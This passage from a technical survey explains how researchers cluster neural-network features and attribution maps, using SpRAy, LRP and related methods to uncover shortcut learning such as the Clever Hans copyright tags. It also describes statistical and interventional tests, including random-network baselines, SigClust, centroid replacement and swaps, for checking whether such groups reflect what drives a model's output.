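Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if not, and hᵢ accounts for how often it is active. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for the other features. A large positive or negative value suggests that the two features belong to the same concept.

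The researchers tested five measures on nine features, three each for days, colours and temperatures. The Ising model and a simpler measure of how often features are active together separated the three concepts most clearly. Comparing the features' directions did not separate them. The test was small. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping features after training a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the pattern.

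ADAG would probably separate features for Monday and Thursday because they promote different answers, while the Ising model could group them. A researcher needs the features separated to study how the language model chose "Thursday", but grouped to study how it represents the week.

### Groups learned during training

Another option is to build the groups into the auxiliary model. A block-sparse featurizer replaces each feature's single direction with a block of several directions. For an activation vector x, block g calculates a short list of coefficients:

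a_g(x) = E_g x + b_g

E_g and b_g are learned weights and constants. The featurizer keeps only the k blocks with the longest coefficient vectors and adds up their contributions to reconstruct x. A block of two directions could represent the whole loop of weekdays. The length of its coefficient vector would show that a day is present, and the two coefficients would show which day.

The blocks exist before training, which determines what each one represents, so a concept can still end up in two blocks. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, try to prevent this by using photographs in which people have marked the objects. They initialize some blocks from the activations inside the marked areas, then train blocks to respond to particular kinds of object.

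One study tested 75 blocks on activations from DINOv3, a vision model. It used language models to judge whether pairs of the image patches that activated each block most showed the same kind of object, part or material. The share of pairs judged to match was 93.4% for GGF, 83.4% for an alternative called SLiCS, and 67.9% for an ordinary block-sparse featurizer trained with the same object labels.

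The advantage partly carried over to kinds of object excluded from the guidance. At a false alarm rate of about 5%, one block detected 66.1% of the image crops containing such an object, compared with 59.2% for the ordinary featurizer with the same labels.

Training with human labels makes groups easier for people to recognise. It also makes a group's coherence weaker evidence about the network's own organisation, because some of the categories came from the people who labelled the photographs.

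### What the choice of features fixes

A grouping method can only sort the features it receives. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained, so no supernode can include what the model does with that part. Pruning also removes features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, traces links for only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, partly to save memory.

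Freezing attention also limits what a supernode can explain. An attribution graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt and promoted "Austin", but not why attention moved it there. Birardi and Paulo left attention free to change during their swaps, and they suspect this difference caused some of the failures.

The number of features in a group depends partly on the auxiliary model. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several finer ones. Bhalla and colleagues also point out that separate training runs can divide the same continuous concept differently. A supernode with 20 features is therefore not necessarily more important to the model than one with five.

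Features can be easy to describe even when the model has learned nothing. Birardi and Paulo cite 2025 work by Heap and colleagues, which found that sparse autoencoders can get similar automatic description scores whether they are trained on a normal transformer or on one with random weights.

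## How inputs are grouped by what drove the output

Some methods for grouping a model's parts compare how much each part contributed to the output. Researchers can group inputs the same way, by clustering the parts' contributions to each output instead of their activations.

Suppose a layer with two neurons produces the vectors below for four inputs, and the network's output is simply the second number. The output weights are then 0 and 1, and multiplying each activation by its weight gives its contribution:

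| Input | Activation vector | Output | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (10, −1) | −1 | (0, −1) |
| 3 | (−10, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (−10, −1) | −1 | (0, −1) |

With two groups, k-means on the activation vectors puts input 1 with 2 and input 3 with 4, because the first number varies far more than the second. The average silhouette score is about 0.90, close to the maximum. But each group contains one input with an output of 1 and one with an output of −1, so an input's group doesn't help predict its output. Grouping the same vectors by output scores only about −0.45, so anyone choosing between the two groupings by silhouette score would reject the one that matches the decision. Clustering the contributions puts input 1 with 3 and input 2 with 4, which matches the decision exactly.

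Sorting these inputs by output would have given the same groups. Contributions add information when inputs reach the same output in different ways. If the output were the sum of the two numbers, (3, 0) and (0, 3) would both give 3, but their contributions would differ, so clustering would separate them.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Multiplying by the output weights works only when nothing but those weights lies between the activations and the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method from 2015, handles deeper networks by working backwards. It starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons before it, and continues until it reaches the pixels:

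Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the share, or relevance, of neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to neuron j, usually its activation times the connecting weight.

Suppose an output of 6 comes from two neurons, which contribute 4 and 2. Pixel A supplies three quarters of the first neuron's input and one quarter of the second's, and pixel B supplies the rest. Pixel A then receives a relevance of 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 and pixel B receives 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, which add up to the output. Colouring each pixel by its relevance gives a heatmap of the parts of the picture that counted for or against the answer.

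### Spectral relevance analysis

A heatmap explains one answer, and few people will read thousands of them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the heatmaps of a whole class of images:

1. LRP produces an attribution map for each image.
2. The software shrinks all the maps to the same small size.
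3. It builds a similarity graph, for example by linking each map to its nearest neighbours. A link's strength can fall with distance along the same bell curve that t-SNE uses.
4. As in ADAG's clustering of neurons, it calculates the graph Laplacian, L, from the link strengths and takes each map's coordinates from the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.
5. A clustering algorithm groups the coordinates, and a person looks at the images and heatmaps in each group to work out what the model relied on.

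If the contribution map of each of the four inputs above links only to its nearest neighbour, input 1 links to 3 and input 2 links to 4, both with a strength of 1. The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0, 2 and 2. Each zero corresponds to a separate piece of the graph, so the jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups. The first two eigenvectors can be (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), which give inputs 1 and 3 the coordinates (1, 0) and inputs 2 and 4 the coordinates (0, 1). Real graphs rarely fall into separate pieces, so users look for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump, called the eigengap.

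### Horses, aeroplanes and Clever Hans

Lapuschkin and colleagues studied an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection carried a copyright tag naming their source, and the classifier had learned to recognise the tag. They named their paper after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.

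SpRAy sorted the horse pictures into four groups. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, and on wooden hurdles and similar surroundings in another. It relied on the tag in the other two, one made up of portrait pictures and the other of landscape pictures. This shortcut probably produced two groups because the tag falls in a different place in each format.

When the researchers cut the tag out of the pictures, the classifier's "horse" score fell greatly, and when they added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". These results are stronger evidence of a shortcut than the clusters are.

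The researchers first noticed the tag by reading individual heatmaps, and SpRAy then found it without their help, though the example is often told as SpRAy's discovery. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older technique and not a neural network. Removing the tag barely changed the output of a neural network tested on the same pictures.

SpRAy did reveal a new shortcut in that neural network. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. The network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding. People had missed this when they read heatmaps for all 20 classes. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

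### A thousand classes

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) extended SpRAy to ImageNet in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many for a person to compare by their eigenvalues, so they gave each class a separability score and inspected the highest-scoring classes first. The score is high when a class's clusters are compact and far apart. The images in one garbage truck cluster shared a watermark, and a cluster in the class "stole" showed mannequins wearing stoles, with high relevance on their heads.

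The score was useful for choosing which classes to inspect, but a low score did not rule out a shortcut. Among the 20 top-scoring classes, the score was a good predictor of whether the researchers would judge a shortcut to be present. Among 63 random classes and the 20 lowest-scoring ones, it was little better than chance, and a few of the lowest-scoring classes also contained suspected shortcuts. In the class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters held ordinary examples, and only the third, which showed men's upper bodies, suggested a shortcut.

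Clusters can also miss a shortcut that the model has learned. In a separate test, Anders and colleagues took each of the ten handwritten digits in turn, coloured 20% of its images and trained a network on the result. The network trained with coloured 8s tended to classify other coloured digits as 8s, but its clusters did not reveal this.

### Five datasets with known shortcuts

The most thorough independent test of SpRAy dates from April 2026. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained image classifiers on data in which they already knew the shortcut:

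| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small red square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | The person's sex |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? | Size of the follicle |

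Two classes and two values of the shortcut make four groups. The researchers kept Follicles at its natural proportions and made two versions of every other dataset, each with 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut predicts the class 98% of the time, so the groups have 490, 10, 10 and 490 images. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut is skewed in only one class, and the groups have 250, 250, 490 and 10 images.

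Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy to label each image with its shortcut value. They obtained usable labels for five of the nine versions. The table gives the share of images in each of SpRAy's groups that belonged there:

| Version | True group sizes | Correct labels in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 490, 10, 10, 490 | 100%, 100%, 81.8%, 99.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 250, 250, 490, 10 | 99.2%, 98.4%, 99.8%, 100% |
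| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 490, 10, 10, 490 | 99.1%, 20.0%, 58.3%, 99.4% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 250, 250, 490, 10 | 71.3%, 64.5%, 99.8%, 81.8% |
| Follicles | Uneven | 87.3%, 76.1%, 63.4%, 96.5% |

Both versions of CelebA Blond and the asymmetric version of CelebA Smiling gave no usable labels. The symmetric version of Camelyon17 gave labels for only one of its two classes.

Overall accuracy would make these labels look much better than they are. In CelebA Smiling, SpRAy's labels placed 30 images in the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only 6 belonged there. About 96% of the labels across all 1,000 images were correct, but labelling every smiling face "bold" and every other face "faint", without looking at the watermarks, would have been correct for 98%.

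### Correcting models with imperfect groups

Many methods for removing a shortcut require labels showing which images contain it. Delzer and Bender tested four such methods with true labels and with labels from SpRAy. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO retrains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where it does badly. P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from the activations, and RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.

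They measured success by average group accuracy, which gives all four groups equal weight. These are the averages across the five versions with usable labels:

| Method | True labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% |

With SpRAy's labels, every method except DFR kept more than three quarters of its improvement. Imperfect groups can therefore still help correct a model, but these averages leave out the four versions where SpRAy failed.

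Individual results were erratic. On the symmetric Squares data, SpRAy's labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet RR-ClArC reached 86.8% with SpRAy's labels and 79.6% with the true ones. On Follicles, RR-ClArC reached 79.8% with the true labels but only 68.8% with SpRAy's, which was worse than no correction. The researchers attribute much of this to how they chose the final settings. In most versions, the validation set had only two images from each small group, so one lucky prediction could decide which model they kept.

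A fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels and averaged 85.0% on the same five versions. It alters images until the model changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The comparison favours CFKD because the teacher was a model trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. In practice, a human expert would have to be the teacher.

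### Why the groups were hard to find

SpRAy worked well on Squares, where the shortcut is simple and looks much the same in every picture. A person's sex is harder for SpRAy because a classifier can infer it from a beard, make-up, a hairstyle or the shape of a chin. Two images that involve the same shortcut can therefore have very different heatmaps.

Very small groups can also be hard to separate because their members have too few neighbours within the group. If the similarity graph links each map to its 20 nearest neighbours, a member of a group of ten can link to only nine fellow members, so at least 11 of its links must lead outside the group, however distinctive the group is. Using fewer neighbours avoids this but makes large groups more likely to break up.

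Small group sizes cannot explain all of the inaccurate labels. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, SpRAy's labels were least accurate for the two groups of 250 images, where guessing would have been right half the time. Delzer and Bender note that the colour difference between the hospitals is often subtle. In CelebA Smiling, the watermark varied continuously from transparent to opaque, so the two groups came from a cut-off at 0.5 and may not have been separate in the model.

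Other patterns also affected the clusters. Some Camelyon17 images had a black bar across them, and SpRAy grouped these together instead of separating the hospitals. In CelebA Blond, the maps often formed groups by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these cases as failures because the groups did not match the shortcut they had chosen. But the model may have used the black bar or the background, in which case the clusters would have been faithful to its decisions. The study had no labels for testing this, so its results measure how well SpRAy recovers a known shortcut rather than how faithful its clusters are to the model's decisions.

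Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers drew t-SNE and UMAP maps of the coordinates and outlined the groups by hand. They tried many settings and knew what they were looking for, so a user with no shortcut in mind would probably do worse. The choice of layer mattered most. For Squares, attributions from a middle layer gave clearer groups than those from a late layer, while the other datasets usually needed one of the last two layers before the output. The quality of individual heatmaps was a poor predictor of the quality of the groups. In CelebA, heatmaps that made sense to people often gave bad groups, while in Squares, worse-looking heatmaps often gave excellent ones.

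### Brain outlines in Alzheimer's scans

Medical researchers have also used attribution clusters in a supporting role. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained networks to distinguish 990 brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from 990 scans of people without it. Skull-stripping, a common preparation step that removes everything outside the brain from a scan, raised accuracy from 71.1% to 81.6%.

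LRP maps showed that the networks trained on stripped scans relied mainly on the edge of the brain. The researchers also clustered the maps with SpRAy, but their main evidence comes from scans in which they turned every point black or white, which removed the texture of the brain tissue and kept its outline. Networks trained on three such versions of the stripped scans still scored between 78.1% and 81.6%.

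The outline of the brain is more relevant than a copyright tag, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain. But the outline also depends on the skull-stripping software. When the researchers tested the networks on scans from their own region, accuracy fell to 72.9% with stripped scans and stayed at about 72% with unstripped ones, so the advantage of skull-stripping disappeared. Stripping had also introduced a systematic difference in brain volume between the two collections of scans, which may explain the fall.

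### What the clusters inherit from the attribution method

A cluster of attribution maps cannot be more faithful to the model than the maps are. LRP is a family of rules for computing these maps, and the choice of rule changes the maps and therefore the distances between them. Some rules, for example, give extra weight to positive contributions. Anders and colleagues used one rule near the pixels, another in the middle layers and a third near the output.

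A relevance map can misrepresent what the output depends on even when LRP's rules are applied correctly. Suppose a neuron outputs the sum of its two inputs, capped at 1. If both inputs are 1, LRP gives each a relevance of 0.5, but removing either one would leave the output at 1. Clustering many such maps would repeat the error across a group rather than correct it.

Maps also differ in ways that have little to do with what drove the output. Two pictures can get the same answer for the same reason but with scores of 1 and 10, and the second map will be ten times as strong. Scaling the maps to equal length removes this difference. Differences in position are harder to remove, as the two groups of tagged horse pictures suggest. Using attributions to a later layer's neurons instead of to pixels can help, because those neurons may respond to the same thing wherever it appears. However, people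 can't read the resulting maps as pictures.

People can even make attributions misleading on purpose. Anders and colleagues cite research in which people altered models to produce arbitrary attribution maps without changing the models' predictions.

### When activation clusters and attribution clusters disagree

For a layer connected directly to the output, the two kinds of clustering differ only in how they measure distance. The squared distance between the contributions of inputs a and b is

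Σ wᵢ² (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

where wᵢ is the output weight of neuron i. Without the weights, this is the squared distance between the activation vectors. Clustering the contributions therefore amounts to clustering the activations after stretching each axis by its weight. Inputs 1 and 3 in the opening example have a squared distance of 400 in activations and 0 in contributions.

Grouping inputs by activations and by attribution maps should give similar groups when the activity that varies most also has a large effect on the output. This seems to have happened in the cat-and-dog network, where both reflected the coloured squares. The groups should differ when most of the variation does not affect the output. This is more likely in early and middle layers, which carry information that later layers may discard, and in networks like the one Lampinen and colleagues discussed, where a property that mattered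 to the output was barely visible in the activations.

Attribution clusters also depend on which output is chosen. If the four-vector network had another output equal to the first number, attributions for that output would group input 1 with input 2, as the activations do. Activation clusters don't depend on this choice because they describe each input's state at a layer.

In networks with non-linear steps, attribution clustering can also separate inputs that activation clustering would put together. Two inputs with nearly identical activations can fall on opposite sides of a threshold, so that a neuron contributes to one answer and not to the other.

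Anders and colleagues showed how a shortcut can be hard to detect in activations. They added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in a training set, then scored each aeroplane picture by how far its activation vector lay from the average along the direction of greatest variation. The score identified the patched pictures no better than chance (area under the ROC curve about 0.5). The same score would fail on the four vectors, which vary most in their first number and are all equally far from the average in that number.

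When the researchers instead put the patch on pictures of other things and labelled those pictures as aeroplanes, the score identified them perfectly. Those pictures stood out because they contained no aeroplane. The researchers did not test whether attribution clusters would have found the patch on real aeroplanes. The network may have relied on the patch only slightly there, since it could also recognise the aeroplane itself.

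### Tracing a cluster back to the input

Attribution can also explain why an algorithm put an input in a particular cluster. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, rewrote k-means as a small neural network so that LRP could run backwards through it. The score for belonging to cluster c is, in essence, how much closer the input is to that cluster's centroid, μ_c, than to the nearest rival, μ_k:

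‖x − μ_k‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖² = 2(μ_c − μ_k) · x + ‖μ_k‖² − ‖μ_c‖²

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the input's numbers plus a constant, as in an ordinary neuron. In the four-vector example, k-means produces the centroids (10, 0) and (−10, 0). For input 1, the score is 40 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 400, which comes entirely from the first number, even though the model's output depends only on the second. A correct explanation of a cluster assignment can therefore point to something that had no effect on the model's output.

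If the clusters come from a network's activations, LRP can continue back through the network to the pixels. Kauffmann and colleagues made eight clusters of activation vectors at each of three layers of VGG-16, an image classifier. For a picture of a spiral, the earliest of the three layers grouped edges by angle and colour, which mattered less at the next layer. The heatmaps show which pixels placed a patch in its cluster, so a user doesn't have to guess from a few cropped examples.

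The technique can also show that a grouping makes sense when it doesn't match the expected categories. Kauffmann and colleagues clustered messages from 20 online newsgroups, and only 45% of the messages belonged to the most common newsgroup in their cluster. But one cluster contained two messages from different newsgroups for which the explanation highlighted words such as "evidence", "court" and "warrant", so the cluster had grouped messages about legal matters.

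## How to test whether groups match the model's decisions

Clustering attributions instead of activations can bring the groups closer to the model's decisions, but attributions are only estimates. The most direct test is to change the activations and measure how the output changes. Before that, researchers can use easier tests to reject groups that disappear when the clustering is repeated, appear just as clearly in an untrained network, or fail to predict the output.

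### Repeating the clustering

The simplest check is to cluster again with new random seeds and new inputs. Groups that change from run to run are probably accidents of the procedure. To compare two samples with no inputs in common, a researcher can cluster each sample, use both results to sort a third set of inputs, and calculate the adjusted Rand index between the two sortings. Specht and colleagues used one fixed seed throughout, so it is unclear how many of the roughly 300 groups they found per layer would reappear.

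Arbitrary groups can also be stable. K-means software usually tries several starting points and keeps the best result, so it would split the evenly spaced numbers from 1 to 12 in the same place nearly every time.

### Comparing with structureless data

SigClust, a test from 2008, checks for real groups by comparing the data with artificial data that have none. It defines a cluster as data from a single Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud that may be stretched in some directions. As *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit* (2019) explains, SigClust splits the data in two with k-means and calculates

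T = Σ min(‖x − c₁‖², ‖x − c₂‖²) / Σ ‖x − x̄‖²

where c₁ and c₂ are the two centres and x̄ is the overall average. A low T means that the split accounts for most of the spread. The software then simulates many data sets from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real data, and counts how often they give a T as low as the real one. The covariance records how much each neuron varies and how each pair of neurons varies together, so the simulated data have the same overall shape as the real data but no clusters.

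The numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 have a T of 4/125.5, or 0.03. A large sample from a one-dimensional Gaussian has a T of 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. But thousands of evenly spread numbers have a T of 0.25, so the test would reject a single Gaussian even though the numbers have no gap. *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015) notes that evenly spread data may not count as one cluster under this definition. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) more cautiously describes a result that exceeds this kind of comparison as evidence of structure beyond the mean and covariance.

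The test can also miss real groups. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) found that standard SigClust could not confirm a split between outliers and the rest of the data. High-dimensional data are also a problem because the test requires estimating the covariance, which has about 8.4 million separate numbers for a layer with 4,096 neurons. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) extends the test to trees of merged groups. It notes that rotating the data leaves only one number per dimension to estimate, but even these are hard to estimate from a small sample.

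The comparison can become useless when one neuron accounts for much of the variance. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) compared directions related to morality in language models with random directions drawn from the same covariance. In a Qwen model, a single dimension accounted for 59% of the variance, and two directions needed a cosine similarity above 0.995 to stand out from random pairs. In OLMo-3, where the largest dimension accounted for 1.4%, the threshold was 0.26. It is sensible to repeat the test after scaling every neuron to the same variance and see whether the result changes.

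*Response to* (2022), a reply in a dispute over subtypes of psychiatric disorders, rejects the approach altogether, arguing that "no structure" has no agreed definition and that a Gaussian is an unproven assumption. This objection doesn't make the comparison worthless, but it is a good reason to state which comparison a group passed.

Groups can pass the test decisively and still be unrelated to the model's output. Suppose thousands of inputs produced the four vectors (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) equally often, and the network's output was the second number. K-means would split the vectors by the first number, with a T of 0.01, compared with 0.37 for a matching Gaussian. The groups would be real, but each would contain both outputs equally often.

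### Comparing with an untrained network

Like learned features, groups of inputs can make sense to people even if the network has learned nothing. Nearly identical photographs usually produce nearly identical activations whatever the weights are, so photographs of snow might form a group in an untrained network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper recommends applying an interpretability method to B copies of the network with random weights and calculating

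p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

For clusters, the score could be the average silhouette score or the share of groups that match a human category. The smallest possible p-value is about 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100. Testing 1,000 groups separately at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce about 50 false positives if none were real. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by 1,000, but this would require at least 19,999 copies. Testing a single score for the whole grouping requires far fewer.

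The paper tested the procedure on probes, which are small models trained to read a property from activations. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. Comparing with random guessing had made the trained model seem much more different from the randomised copies than it was.

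A third experiment used Pythia-160M, a small open language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The vectors that represent tokens before the first layer already explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through randomised layers reduced this to about 38%, while the last trained layers explained significantly more. Training had therefore added to a pattern already present in the token vectors.

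In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. They had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, then measured how well each description identified the tokens that activated its feature. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only for a control in which each token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

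The scores did not capture that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens than features in the randomised models, which mostly responded to one or a few. A group of tokens that all contain the same word may therefore be coherent without reflecting anything the model learned. Groups whose members share a meaning but few words are more likely to reflect something it learned.

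*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises the autoencoder instead of the network. Autoencoders whose feature directions could move only slightly from random starting points reconstructed activations about as well as fully trained ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features, and grouping those features cannot strengthen that evidence.

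Randomly rotating a layer's activations, which the *Dead Salmons* paper lists as a low-compute random comparison, cannot test k-means, Ward's method or the silhouette score. Rotation preserves every straight-line distance, so the groups stay the same. Training the network on shuffled labels instead shows whether the groups depend on learning the task. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes random weights and shuffled labels as necessary but not sufficient checks for attribution methods.

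If the groups are equally clear in untrained copies of the model, training probably did not create them. The trained model may still use them, because later layers can learn to use a distinction already present in the input. For example, the two-pixel pictures differ in which side is brighter before any neuron processes them.

### Measuring how well groups predict the output

A grouping that reflects the model's decisions should help predict the output for new inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes clustering as a simple kind of explanation that can be proved wrong in exactly this way. One measure is the share of output variation that lies between groups:

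share = 1 − Σ ‖yᵢ − m_g(i)‖² / Σ ‖yᵢ − m‖²

Here yᵢ is the model's output for new input i, such as its list of class probabilities. The average output of the input's group is m_g(i), and the overall average is m. Both averages come from the inputs used to make the groups. A share of 1 means the group predicts the output perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than the overall average. In the four-vector example, both k-means groups and the full set of four inputs have an average output of 0, so the share is 0. Grouping by the second number gives a share of 1.

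Testing on new inputs prevents a grouping from scoring well simply because it has many groups. If a researcher sorted 1,000 inputs into 100 groups at random, the groups would explain, on average, about 10% of the variation in the model's decisions on those same inputs. With one input per group, they would explain 100%.

Groups can explain a high share of the variance in the model's probabilities on new inputs just by copying the model's answers. Suppose a model gives four pictures probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 of showing a cat. Sorting them by predicted class, "cat" or "dog", already explains 90% of the variance. A clustering that scores 90% therefore explains no more than the predicted class does, and one that scores 95% explains half of the remaining variance. Calculating the share separately within each predicted class makes it easier to see what the groups add.

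The groups should also predict the model's output better than alternatives with the same number of groups. If 20 groups of activations do no better than 20 groups of raw pixels, the activations have contributed little. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering* (2020) proposed a model that predicts classes from clusters in several layers and should behave like the original without being more complex. The limit on complexity is useful because a prediction that needs thousands of groups may be accurate but too complicated for anyone to use.

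For groups of neurons, researchers can ask whether the group adds anything to what the other neurons already reveal. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) includes a test that fits the model

y = β₀ + β_rest · a_rest + β_C · a_C + error

where y is the response to be predicted, a_C is the activity of the neurons in group C and a_rest is the activity of the others. The group adds information if β_C differs from zero by more than chance would explain. If another neuron duplicates the group's activity, however, the test may find nothing even though the network uses both.

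Groups that predict well can be hard to describe. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a group of 26 learned features whose predictive signal was the strongest in the study and reappeared in a second kind of sample. But the paper reports low confidence in what the group means. It suggests that the group may track a real variable that is hard to name from short texts, or may mix several distinctions that happen to predict well together. The group did not qualify for the paper's intervention test, so it is still unclear which explanation is right. Johnson and colleagues found the opposite problem in their study of model errors, where people could describe groups easily but drew wrong conclusions from them.

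### Replacing activations with centroids

Prediction is still only correlation, so the remaining tests are interventions. In centroid replacement, a researcher swaps each activation vector h for the centroid of its group, μ_g, runs the remaining layers, f, and measures the average change:

change = (1/N) Σ D(f(hᵢ), f(μ_g(i)))

D measures the difference between two outputs, such as whether the model's answer changed. If the output barely changes, the differences within groups don't matter much on those inputs.

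The test should compare this change with the change caused by replacing every vector with the overall average. In the four-vector example, that average is (0, 0), which gives an output of 0 and so changes every output by 1. The k-means centroids, (10, 0) and (−10, 0), also change every output by 1, so those groups preserve none of the information that determines the output. Grouping by the second number gives the centroids (0, 1) and (0, −1), which leave every output unchanged.

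Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) that replacing a model's vectors with cluster centres can preserve its decisions on familiar inputs but change them on others. They trained small two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. Attention depends on comparing vectors called queries and keys, so the researchers clustered those in the second layer with k-means and replaced each vector with its nearest centre.

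On new sentences with familiar bracket patterns, the simplified model's attention and predictions stayed fairly close to the original's. The two models diverged on unfamiliar patterns and deeper nesting, although the original handled the unfamiliar patterns almost perfectly. The researchers suggest that such simplifications preserve broad distinctions, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, but lose finer ones that the model needs for harder sentences. Clustering a sample with deeper nesting might reduce the problem but might not remove it, because a feature that accounts for little of the variation can still be important.

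The models were small and the task was artificial, but the result is a good reason to test groups on inputs unlike those used to form them. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models change during training, likewise argues that explanations should predict when a model will fail and which interventions would change its behaviour.

### Swapping activations within and between groups

A swap test replaces an activation with one recorded from another input. If the groups match the model's decisions, swaps within a group should leave the output almost unchanged, and swaps between groups should change it.

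In the four-vector example, every swap within a k-means group flips the output, because inputs 1 and 2 differ only in the second number, as do inputs 3 and 4. Swapping input 1 with input 3 crosses the boundary between groups but changes nothing, because both have a second number of 1. The table gives the average change in output for each way of grouping the inputs:

| Test | Groups by first number (k-means) | Groups by second number |
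|---|---|---|
| Replace with the centroid | 1 | 0 |
| Swap within a group | 2 | 0 |
| Swap between groups | 1 | 2 |

The k-means groups fail in the clearest possible way, since swaps within a group change the output more than swaps between groups.

When everything the network uses passes through the chosen layer, replacing one input's whole activation vector with another's produces the other input's output, so the test adds nothing to a comparison of the two outputs. Swaps are more informative when they change only part of the network's state, such as one token's vector, one group of neurons or one direction in activation space.

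One such change adds the difference between two centroids to a vector, which moves it from group a to group b without altering anything else about it:

h′ = h + μ_b − μ_a

For the k-means groups, this turns (10, 1) into (−10, 1), and the output stays at 1. For the groups based on the second number, it turns (10, 1) into (10, −1), and the output flips. These results show that the network uses the distinction between the groups based on the second number but does not use the one between the k-means groups.

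Swaps can also reveal influences that removal misses. In an example from the *Dead Salmons* paper, two neurons each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. When the input is 1, switching off one neuron changes nothing because the other is still active, so someone who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. But when the input is 0, swapping in either neuron's value from an input of 1 changes the output to 1.

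Large models may have many such backups. Arora and colleagues, whose ADAG method groups neurons by their causes and effects, switched off one group at a time. Most groups had little effect on the "Austin" answer, but a few had large effects. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the most likely answer, with a probability of 93.4%. The groups with little effect may be irrelevant, but some may duplicate what other groups do.

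Researchers often score a hypothesis by how often it correctly predicts the model's output after a swap, which is called interchange-intervention accuracy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that two incompatible hypotheses can both score highly. A method with enough freedom to choose which part of the activations to swap can find a good match even when the hypothesis is wrong about how the network works. Researchers can limit this risk by fixing the groups and the parts to swap before the test, then running it on new inputs.

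### Removing concepts from language models

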